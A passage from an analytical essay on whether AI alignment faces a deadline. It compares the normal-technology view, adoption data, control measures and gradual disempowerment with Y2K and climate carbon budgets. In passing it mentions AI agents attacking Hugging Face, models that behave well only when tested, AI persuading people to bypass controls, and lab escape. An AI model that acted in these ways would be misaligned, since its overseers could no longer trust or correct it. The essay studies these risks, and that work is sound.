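Barak's objection is that AI's abilities will grow gradually. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection, which would hold even if those abilities jumped overnight. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a technology changes the world only as people put it to use, and that this takes decades. If so, no event in a laboratory can decide everything at once.

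*AI as Normal Technology* also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the label doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress in AI into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of adoption, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organizing work. A laboratory can greatly speed up invention without speeding up the later stages much.

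For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic made a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A prescription is an excellent clue in old records, because doctors use antibiotics to treat sepsis, but a new patient's record won't show one until the doctor has started treatment and no longer needs the warning.

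Faults like this are hard to find in a complicated model, so institutions have good reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or prospects, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these uses still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Driverless cars improved through much the same loop of practice and correction as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours, but the cars needed more than two decades because they had to practice among people.

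In the 2026 talk, Narayanan added measurements showing that AI agents became far more accurate over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy may succeed every time on the same 70 percent of tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks. Or it may fail at random 30 percent of the time on every task, in which case a job made up of five tasks would succeed only 17 percent of the time.

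Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

### How far AI has spread

A survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. AI reached that share in less than two years, while personal computers reached only 20 percent in their first three. But most people used AI only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Personal computers also cost far more to try. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread much more slowly than personal computers did, depending on the measure.

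By July 2026, software engineers had taken up coding agents especially quickly, but Narayanan still saw a huge gap in various occupations between what people could use AI for and what they used it for. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 talk to historians, called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

All this supports the claim that AI spreads slowly, at least outside the computing industry. It matters much less for the deadline, because the few companies that build the most advanced AI barely affect a national average.

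### Keeping power from capable systems

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable. A more capable system may gain more power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, and with enough power it could escape human control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it uses that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus instead on keeping it from gaining that power.

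Narayanan and Kapoor think engineers already have many ways to do this. Monitoring can alert people when a system behaves unexpectedly, and a circuit breaker can stop it automatically, as stock exchanges stop trading when prices move too violently. Under the security principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, a system could persuade people to bypass many of these controls.

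Alignment has a smaller part in this plan. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a scammer, so email filters and secure browsers have to provide much of the protection. On misaligned goals, *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a robot sent to the store to get paperclips "as quickly as possible". It argues that if the robot stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. Like Barak's argument about warnings from weaker systems, this applies only to systems that misbehave early.

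Market pressure may help make AI safer. Among companies developing driverless cars, the cautious Waymo did better than the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its license. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that competition did not make social media safe, partly because particular harms were hard to trace to a particular company's product.

They call a catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and research might show this. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations ruled that out. The comparison also supports the deadline argument. The observations were useful only because astronomers made them before 2032, and research into whether alignment has a deadline may likewise have to be finished before that deadline.

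### Resilience instead of a finish line

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect one decisive event, so they want societies to become resilient, able to take a shock, limit the damage and keep working. They recommend early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defenses against attacks that are already possible. None of this work has to be complete by a particular date, and most of it would be useful even if they were wrong about AI.

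They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They doubt that anyone could enforce it as training becomes cheaper and knowledge spreads. It would also make everyone's safety depend on a few companies, so a single stolen model could defeat the policy.

Policymakers can't satisfy both sides on open releases. Releasing models openly helps defenders and reduces concentration of power, but it could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open releases and prepare to reverse course if AI develops differently than they expect. Someone who accepts premise 4 would answer that nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it.

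Their position has moved a little since 2025. Narayanan now says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organization that will try to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they say resilience, the most neglected defense today, "must become central".

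### Three kinds of gradualness

People who say that AI will arrive gradually may mean that its capabilities will rise smoothly, that people will adopt it slowly, or that many companies and countries will have similar systems. Each of these could be true without the others, and they affect the deadline differently.

Smooth growth in capability blurs the deadline but doesn't remove it. Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year on some scale, and the dangerous level is between 40 and 70 points above today's. AI will then cross the threshold in four to seven years. As Barak's critics pointed out, AI still crosses it, but nobody can say exactly when it will, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it has. This uncertainty has arguably begun with a lesser threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic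 risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Slow adoption could remove the single deadline, but only if AI's ability to do irreparable harm comes entirely from power that people have knowingly given it. Hospitals, power companies and armies would then become dangerously dependent on AI at different times, and a survivable disaster in one would serve as a warning to the others.

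The deadline is the earliest date on which any route leads to catastrophe. Suppose AI could do irreparable damage through the power grid in 2045, through automated armies in 2040, and by escaping from a laboratory in 2030. Slower adoption by power companies and armies might delay the later two dates by decades, but the deadline would still be 2030.

If many actors have similar systems, a rogue system faces others about as strong as itself, and the first developer to reach that level doesn't determine everyone's future. The extent to which this holds depends on the speed of progress. A developer with a three-month lead is 19 percent ahead if capability doubles every year, but has a system eight times as capable as its rivals' if capability doubles every month. The balance between rivals could therefore disappear when AI begins to improve itself quickly.

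Similar systems might also share a fault, or work together, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The more people have a dangerous system, the more likely someone is to misuse it. If 100 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 63 percent.

If AI spreads gradually, there may be no single date to prepare for, because the danger is continuous and people are never permanently safe from it.

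### The laboratory does not wait

Whether slow adoption removes the deadline therefore depends on whether catastrophe could happen without wide adoption. AI companies use their strongest models themselves before anyone else can, so recursive self-improvement requires adoption only by a few thousand of the world's keenest users. It does not require institutions such as hospitals to change their procedures. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading American laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. The waiting periods that Amodei proposes apply to this internal use.

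The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the evaluators tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

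The estimate is shaky. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analyzed, and it is 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and was about to offer its shares to the public. Still, the evaluators measured how fast the models improved, not how much code AI wrote, so the finding does not depend on equating more code with more progress.

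AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers they produced. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but denies that this will lead to a sudden takeoff. If that is right, capabilities may rise smoothly, which makes the threshold easier to approach with care, but a laboratory could still reach it before AI has spread through the rest of the economy.

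Narayanan answers that self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic transformation and superintelligence are four separate developments, and none of them implies another. A cure for cancer, for instance, needs clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years however clever the inventor is. This is a good argument against expecting a laboratory to transform the economy overnight, but a weaker one against catastrophe, because destructive uses of AI don't need approval, satisfied customers or a redesigned factory.

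Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* places most of the risk in deployment rather than development. The attack on Hugging Face is a small counterexample, because it came from agents that OpenAI was still testing. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI traced it to those agents, so the incident also shows the value of defenses outside the lab.

Attackers may also adopt AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning about sepsis implies that adoption should be fast where errors have little consequence for the user. A hospital can't use a tool that misses two thirds of its sepsis cases, but a criminal who sends 10,000 fraudulent messages with a 1 percent success rate still has 100 victims. This is only an inference, because researchers know very little about how attackers use AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

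Narayanan and Kapoor think that powerful AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before anyone attacks. But defenses also have to spread. If attackers take one year to adopt a new tool and hospitals take five to adopt the defense, slow diffusion leaves the hospitals exposed for four years.

### Losing control by degrees

Slow adoption may be dangerous even if no AI escapes or attacks anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people hand over their influence bit by bit and eventually can't get it back.

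"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. About 60 percent of American national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Firms need workers, so people have money to spend, and firms make what those people want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator can't neglect everyone. Cultures also depend on people, since a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

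If AI does the work that people do now, states and cultures would depend less on people. States that live on oil revenue already rely less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same. Machines in a police force would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as human officers might. Ideas could spread among AI systems even if they harmed every person who held them.

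Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society can rescue another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the government just as it stops depending on them. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to lobby against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people become richer while their share of influence shrinks, so the loss may look like good news. In the more extreme one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure basic necessities, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Rising wages would not prove that people are safe, because in the paper's simplified model wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Kulveit and colleagues suggest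 tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for how well a society serves its members.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a different kind of danger, with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. That is a large assumption, because the process might take decades and voters could rebel during that time, as they have against other technologies.

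Narayanan partly shares the worry. He says a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned. But he thinks societies can refuse to give AI that control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate the firms and countries that refuse.

Which of them is right may depend on how reliable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That holds while human supervision improves the results. More reliable AI would be safer to adopt, but once it makes fewer mistakes alone than with a person checking it, the same markets would reward companies for removing the person.

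Aligning each system would not prevent this, because every AI could be doing what its user intends. People could still lose control even if researchers solved alignment well before T_C.

If AI spreads gradually, there would be no obvious date to prepare for, but people could still act too late. Suppose people make 90 percent of important economic decisions today and their share falls by three percentage points a year. If they can reverse the trend only while they make at least 60 percent, they have ten years, or twenty if 30 percent is enough. They don't know which threshold is right, and they might be richer than ever when they cross it.

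The gradual spread of AI creates many smaller deadlines, but it leaves the laboratory's deadline in place and makes it harder to see. At the smaller deadlines, AI can do harm only with power that people choose to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is sound there, because a society that misses one of these deadlines can learn from it. To remove the laboratory's deadline, somebody would have to show that an AI system can't get the power it needs unless people grant it.

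## What does the Y2K repair effort show about fixed deadlines?

The Y2K repair effort had a deadline that nobody disputed and no government or company could postpone. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and their owners had to repair them before January 1, 2000. By contrast, people disagree about when the deadline for alignment will arrive, and some doubt that it exists.

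### Two missing digits

In 1999, a program that stored 1950 as 50 could work out that someone born that year was 49, because 99 − 50 = 49. In 2000, it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. Loeb explains in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026) that some programs would keep running, some would fill databases with wrong figures and others would stop working, and that it was almost impossible to predict which.

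Leaving the century out of dates made sense in the 1960s, when computer storage was very expensive and a punched card had only 80 columns. Alan Greenspan, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, wrote such programs and said it had never occurred to him that they would last more than a few years. Technical standards published in 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years, and programmers kept using them after storage became cheap.

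Some experts saw the problem early. Neumann (2020) recalls in *Y2K Redux* that the developers of Multics, an early operating system, noticed it in the programming language COBOL in 1965. The computer scientist Robert Bemer published a warning in 1971. But when researchers surveyed 535 British organizations in May 1995, only 8 percent had carried out a full audit.

### How people repaired it

The software engineer Martyn Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work for several years. His *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) describes how a typical project worked.

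An organization first had to find everything that might contain a date. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10 percent used dates. About 4 percent of those, or about three controllers, had a fault.

Organizations had too much to repair at once, so they started with the systems they could not operate without and postponed many of the others. Most companies aimed to finish by December 1998, to have a year to spare.

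The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. This was expensive, because programmers had to change the programs, the stored data and every connected system consistently. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for guessing the century. If the pivot is p, the program reads a two-digit year y as

2000 + y if y < p, and 1900 + y otherwise.

With a pivot of 20, the program reads 19 as 2019 and 20 as 1920. Connected systems need the same pivot. If one uses 20 and another uses 30, the first reads a card's expiry year of 25 as 1925 and rejects the card, while the second accepts it until 2025. The original fault also comes back when the calendar reaches the pivot year.

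Engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and no one could enter or leave. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, and the computers failed to recognize the date and shut down the reactor.

Organizations also prepared for faults they had missed. They put extra staff on duty over the New Year and made plans to do essential work by hand.

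### What it cost and what went wrong

The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published its final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, in February 2000. The report put the federal government's own spending at about $8.5 billion. The Commerce Department estimated total American spending at about $100 billion, while the consulting firm Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $300 billion to $500 billion, but Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor.

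The committee knew of hundreds of failures after the date, none of which caused serious disruption. About $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A video store in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for supposedly renting a film for 100 years. The repairs themselves caused some failures, including one that left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

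One Y2K failure did lasting harm. In January 2000, a computer system used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody discovered the fault until a health visitor noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

The total number of failures is unknown because organizations had no reason to publicize them. The committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

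Some of the repairs worked only until a set date. In a New Scientist article reposted by Shannon (2020), the journalist Donna Lu reports an estimate that 80 percent of computers had relied on windowing, and says that some of these failed in January 2020. Her examples include parking meters, but those may have had a different fault. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* traces the failure of New York's meters to an anti-fraud setting that their operator had not updated. In *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, Ducklin also doubts that it was a Y2K fault, because card payments reportedly stopped on January 2 instead of New Year's Day.

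### Was the effort necessary?

The Australian economist John Quiggin predicted before the date that little would happen. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the money was wasted and that people should have left most systems alone until they failed.

His main evidence comes from those who did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. A British task force advised travelers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Neither country suffered serious disruption, nor did the many small businesses and schools that had done almost nothing.

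Quiggin also thinks people could have known this in advance. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system reportedly failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is too confident, because if one critical failure was expected in 1999, there was more than a one in three chance of seeing none that year, and about two would have been expected in 2000.

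Defenders of the effort reply that latecomers benefited from other people's work. Repairing a line of business software cost one or two dollars in 1996, but automatic tools later reduced this to a few cents. Suppliers corrected products they sold everywhere, and multinational companies pressed for repairs in the countries where they operated. The Senate committee adds that many organizations abroad just set their clocks back.

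Italy had also done more than Quiggin's account suggests. Thomas cites estimates that it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines were a rough measure of how much each country relied on digital systems. These figures probably make Italy look better prepared than it was, because they leave out earlier years, when the United States was already working hard on repairs.

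Quiggin accepts that very poor countries had fewer computers to go wrong, but calls this explanation absurd for Italy. He also asks why Australia didn't rely on other countries' work if latecomers could. Perhaps Australia could have, but not every country could have done so, because somebody had to develop the tools and make the suppliers act.

The warnings about microchips built into machines were badly wrong. In early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail, but by the end of the year, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent. Thomas admits that people exaggerated the threat, some to sell equipment and others to get anyone to act.

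The two sides agree more than they seem to. In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that the repairs made sense for large organizations whose critical systems needed correct dates. He objects to the money spent on everything else, including checks on microwave ovens.

### Judging a disaster that did not happen

The quiet New Year in 2000 gives almost no evidence about whether the Y2K danger was real, because a successful repair and a false alarm would both lead to one. Suppose someone initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the danger was real and the repairs were good, the chance of a quiet New Year was perhaps 95 percent. If it was a false alarm, the chance was 99 percent. The quiet New Year then lowers this person's probability that the danger was real from 50 percent to 49 percent.

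Unprepared countries such as Italy provide better evidence. If the danger was real and nothing protected them, they might have had only a 20 percent chance of avoiding trouble. The fact that they avoided it would then reduce the probability that the danger was real to 16 percent. But if other countries' tools and suppliers raised that chance to 60 percent, the probability would fall only to 37 percent. The strength of the evidence from Italy therefore depends on how much help it got.

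A careful study could have helped estimate how much damage the Y2K repairs prevented, for example by setting the clocks forward on a random sample of unrepaired machines and recording how much damage each failure would have done. Quiggin knows of no serious evaluation. Australia's program cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the official account of it was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

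He blames people's incentives. A manager who advised waiting would have taken the blame for any failure and received little credit for the savings, while one who had everything checked could attribute the quiet New Year to the checks.

AI companies could face the same difficulty. If they spend heavily on alignment and no catastrophe follows, some people will conclude that the work succeeded and others that it was never needed. The companies could not safely find out who was right by running an unaligned superintelligence, the way owners of old computers could by running an unrepaired one.

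### The comparison with AI

Several writers on AI have used Y2K to make different points. The forum post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* presents it as a rare case of the world working together to prevent a catastrophe, and expresses hope that people will do the same with AI. Loeb thinks talk of doomsday distracts from the more ordinary danger of building AI into banking, telecommunications and other essential services to save money, as societies once did with two-digit dates. The comparison also appears in opinion columns such as Smith's *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (2026). Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts' warnings about other dangers, such as climate change.

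How far the comparison holds depends on the premise.

Premise 1 requires a threshold beyond which a fault could be catastrophic. Engineers knew exactly what the Y2K fault was, but they overestimated how far failures would spread between systems. With AI, researchers are unsure about both the fault and the damage. *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (Bryan, 2026) adds that nobody wanted the date bug, whereas millions of people are trying to make AI more powerful.

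Premise 2, that the date does not wait, was literally true of Y2K. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that the Australian Treasury described the timing as "known precisely". There was also no race between rivals, since no company could make 2000 arrive sooner.

Some systems reached the date early, however, and their failures were useful warnings. Credit cards issued in 1997 could expire in 2000, and about 10 percent of Visa's card machines could not handle those that did. Visa asked banks to temporarily stop issuing such cards, then threatened to fine those that did not fix their machines. These early failures had the same cause as the later ones, so what people learned from them still applied. Barak and his critics disagree about whether lessons from early AI failures will apply to later ones.

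The Y2K repair work also fits premise 3 far better than alignment does. Repairing dates did not make computers more capable, and thousands of people could do it at the same time. Deloitte had to hire an aircraft hangar to house the consultants working for General Motors in Europe. A British standard defined success in four short rules, including that no date should interrupt a system's operation.

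Perhaps the greatest difference between Y2K repair and alignment is the clock test, in which engineers set a computer's date forward. A program with a date fault fails this test in the same way it would fail on the day. One reader of the forum post thought that being able to see failures in advance so easily must have decided the outcome. An AI model that recognizes a test, by contrast, may behave well only during the test.

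Y2K gives the least support to premise 4 of the argument about AI. People could repair most Y2K failures within hours or days, so Quiggin could recommend waiting for them to happen. The Down's syndrome tests were an exception because the computers kept running and nobody saw the error until it had harmed people. Quiggin's advice would be reckless for a system whose first serious failure might be final, so anyone who uses Y2K to dismiss the danger of AI has to reject premise 4 on other grounds.

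The way a hard date concentrates effort does carry over to alignment. By 1997, most auditors had told their clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof that critical systems would keep working. Company directors who had ignored the problem then had to deal with it and decide which systems mattered most. Quiggin would have combined vigorous repairs to critical systems with monitoring of the rest. The weak form of the deadline argument similarly calls for first doing the safety work that would be useless if it came late.

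But the effort came late even though everyone knew the date. Most organizations did not act until more than 20 years after Bemer's warning, and by then, Quiggin says, it was too late to repair everything cheaply. Many companies rushed to replace their old systems, ran out of time and cut the testing short, which led to failures later. AI developers have no fixed date to force even a late effort, unless people set one.

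## What do carbon budgets show about deadlines that people set?

The calendar fixed the Y2K deadline at January 1, 2000. In climate policy, people set the deadline by choosing a limit on warming and calculating when their emissions will push warming past it. They can postpone that date by emitting less, and it also moves when they choose a different limit or scientists revise an estimate, even though it can look as definite as the Y2K date.

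### From a temperature to a date

Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, and it rises nearly linearly with that total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The *Summary for Policymakers* of its 2021 report, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raise the global temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

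A limit on temperature therefore implies a limit on total emissions. The part that people have not yet used is the remaining carbon budget. To find it, scientists take the warming still allowed, subtract what they expect other pollutants to add, and divide by the warming that each tonne of carbon dioxide causes. In symbols,

B = (L − W − N)/k,

where B is the budget, L the temperature limit, W the warming so far, N the further warming from other pollutants and k the warming per tonne. If people emit E tonnes a year, the time left is B/E.

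The newest full calculation comes from Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*. They put human-caused warming at 1.24°C on average over 2016 to 2025 and expect other pollutants to add 0.10°C. For a limit of 1.5°C, the formula gives 0.16/0.45 × 1,000, or about 356 billion tonnes. That budget starts in the middle of the decade, so they subtract the 213 billion tonnes that people emitted in the second half, and another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost. These rounded figures leave 136 billion tonnes. The published estimate, for a 50 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C, is 130 billion from the start of 2026. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year,

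130/42 ≈ 3.1 years,

so the budget would run out early in 2029.

In 2021 the IPCC gave a budget of 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for the same limit and the same chance. At 42 billion tonnes a year, it would have lasted almost 12 years, until the end of 2031. Emissions stayed close to that rate, but the date still moved nearly three years earlier.

People used about 250 billion tonnes of the budget between 2020 and 2025, and scientists cut another 120 billion when they recalculated it. Most of the recalculation concerned aerosols, tiny particles in polluted air that cool the planet. Cleaning up the air removes some of this cooling, and scientists now think the effect is larger than they did in 2021.

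Estimates also differ between groups. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project, an international team that tracks emissions, put the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). That is 20 billion tonnes more than the estimate Forster and colleagues published in June, although total emissions were heading for a record 43.3 billion tonnes that year.

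Small corrections matter more as the limit approaches. People have emitted roughly 2,640 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850. A correction of 100 billion tonnes is less than 4 percent of that total but about three quarters of the 130 billion that remain in the budget.

### Where people's choices enter

The physics doesn't determine L. In a 1992 treaty, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but didn't say how much warming was dangerous. From the mid-1990s many people settled on 2°C, and the 2015 Paris Agreement added 1.5°C as a more ambitious goal.

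People also have to decide what chance of failure they will accept. The table divides budgets from Forster and colleagues by 42 billion tonnes a year to give the time left from the start of 2026:

| Temperature limit | 17% chance of staying within it | 50% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 8 years | 3 years | 9 months |
| 1.7°C | 22 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| 2°C | 43 years | 25 years | 16 years |

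The deadline for an 83 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C passed in September 2026. Raising the limit to 2°C, with the same chance of staying within it, moves the deadline to 2042.

These figures assume that people also cut other pollutants, for instance by roughly halving methane emissions between 2020 and 2050. Depending on how much they cut, the budgets could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is nearly five years of emissions. Subtracting 200 billion from the middle figure for 1.5°C gives a negative budget, so people would pass the limit even if they stopped emitting carbon dioxide today.

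Finally, people choose how much to emit. If emissions fall in a straight line from E tonnes a year to zero, they average E/2 over the period, so a budget of B tonnes lasts 2B/E years. Emissions have stopped by then, so the deadline never arrives. Starting in 2020 with a budget of 500 billion tonnes, people would have had about 24 years to reach zero, but starting in 2026 with 130 billion, they have about six.

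Slower growth in emissions has already pushed the date back a little. Carbon Brief reports that total emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 percent in the decade before. If emissions had kept growing at the earlier rate, people would have emitted about 34 billion tonnes more, or ten months of emissions at the present level.

### "Twelve years"

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. News headlines turned this into a warning that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. The message spread through school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's protests and the American campaign for a Green New Deal, and in 2019 the British parliament declared a climate emergency.

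The headlines changed the finding by using the low end of a 12-to-34-year range and treating 1.5°C as the point where catastrophe begins. In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, Wagner and Samaras called the deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right".

The year still looks surprisingly accurate. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, it will reach 1.5°C around 2030. But climate scientists do not expect a sudden collapse at that point. The IPCC says that every tonne of CO2 emitted adds to the warming. It cannot rule out abrupt changes, such as much faster melting of the Antarctic ice sheet. These become more likely as the planet warms, but the IPCC does not identify 1.5°C as the threshold for them.

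### The case against climate deadlines

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, called on the IPCC to publicly challenge the 12-year message, which was then at its height. They thought the deadline was artificial and suggested a cliff edge, when most harm from climate change is likely to be intermittent, slow and gradual. If the date passes without disaster, people may become cynical and stop trusting climate science. People who believe in the cliff edge may instead give up once they think they have gone over it.

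A deadline can also distort policy before it arrives. Asayama and colleagues cite research on scarcity, which finds that people short of something concentrate on it, neglect other matters and borrow too much. Governments short of time might judge climate policies only by whether they meet the deadline, and overlook whether they are fair. They might also declare an emergency and use it to justify more authoritarian rule.

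People might also gain time through solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. This could stop the warming quickly without reducing emissions. But people would have to keep reflecting sunlight until they had removed enough carbon dioxide from the air, or indefinitely if they never did.

Climate campaigners have had to replace one deadline with another. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in *Nature*. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looked back at that essay in the week the three years ran out. In 2026 Euronews published *World's carbon budget will be exhausted in three years*.

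The 2017 warning was partly right. The essay said that the Paris goals would become almost unattainable if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020. Emissions did not fall, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable, though the 2°C goal is still within reach. People missed a real deadline for 1.5°C, but it was easy to think the deadline had been false because nothing dramatic happened in 2020.

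### How people respond

There is some evidence that deadlines motivate people. The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment by Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse with more than 1,000 participants. One group read a news article with the 12-year deadline, another read one that mentioned and refuted it, and a control group read nothing.

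Readers of the deadline article thought climate change was more severe than the control group did, and felt more able to act. Readers of the refutation also felt more able to act, perhaps because it told them that action at any time makes a difference. But only the deadline article increased support for political action. The researchers found no sign that it made people give up.

This is evidence against the fear that deadlines cause immediate despair. It doesn't test Asayama and colleagues' main prediction, which is about what people will think after the deadline has passed, perhaps for the third or fourth time. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading any article about climate change.

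The wording of a deadline also affects how people respond to it. The marketing researchers David Faro and Özlem Tetik compared headlines that gave a year with headlines that gave the time left. In a field test with about 20,000 readers of online news, half saw a forecast of drought "by 2030" and the other half saw "within seven years". The second version got 25 percent more engagement, according to London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*. In another study, people were more likely to donate to protect an endangered species when they read how much time it had left.

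Yet 93 percent of the media headlines that Faro and Tetik examined gave a date, perhaps because editors don't want to publish a number they will have to update. A countdown gets more attention than a date, but when somebody resets it, everyone can see that the previous countdown ran out.

### Overshoot

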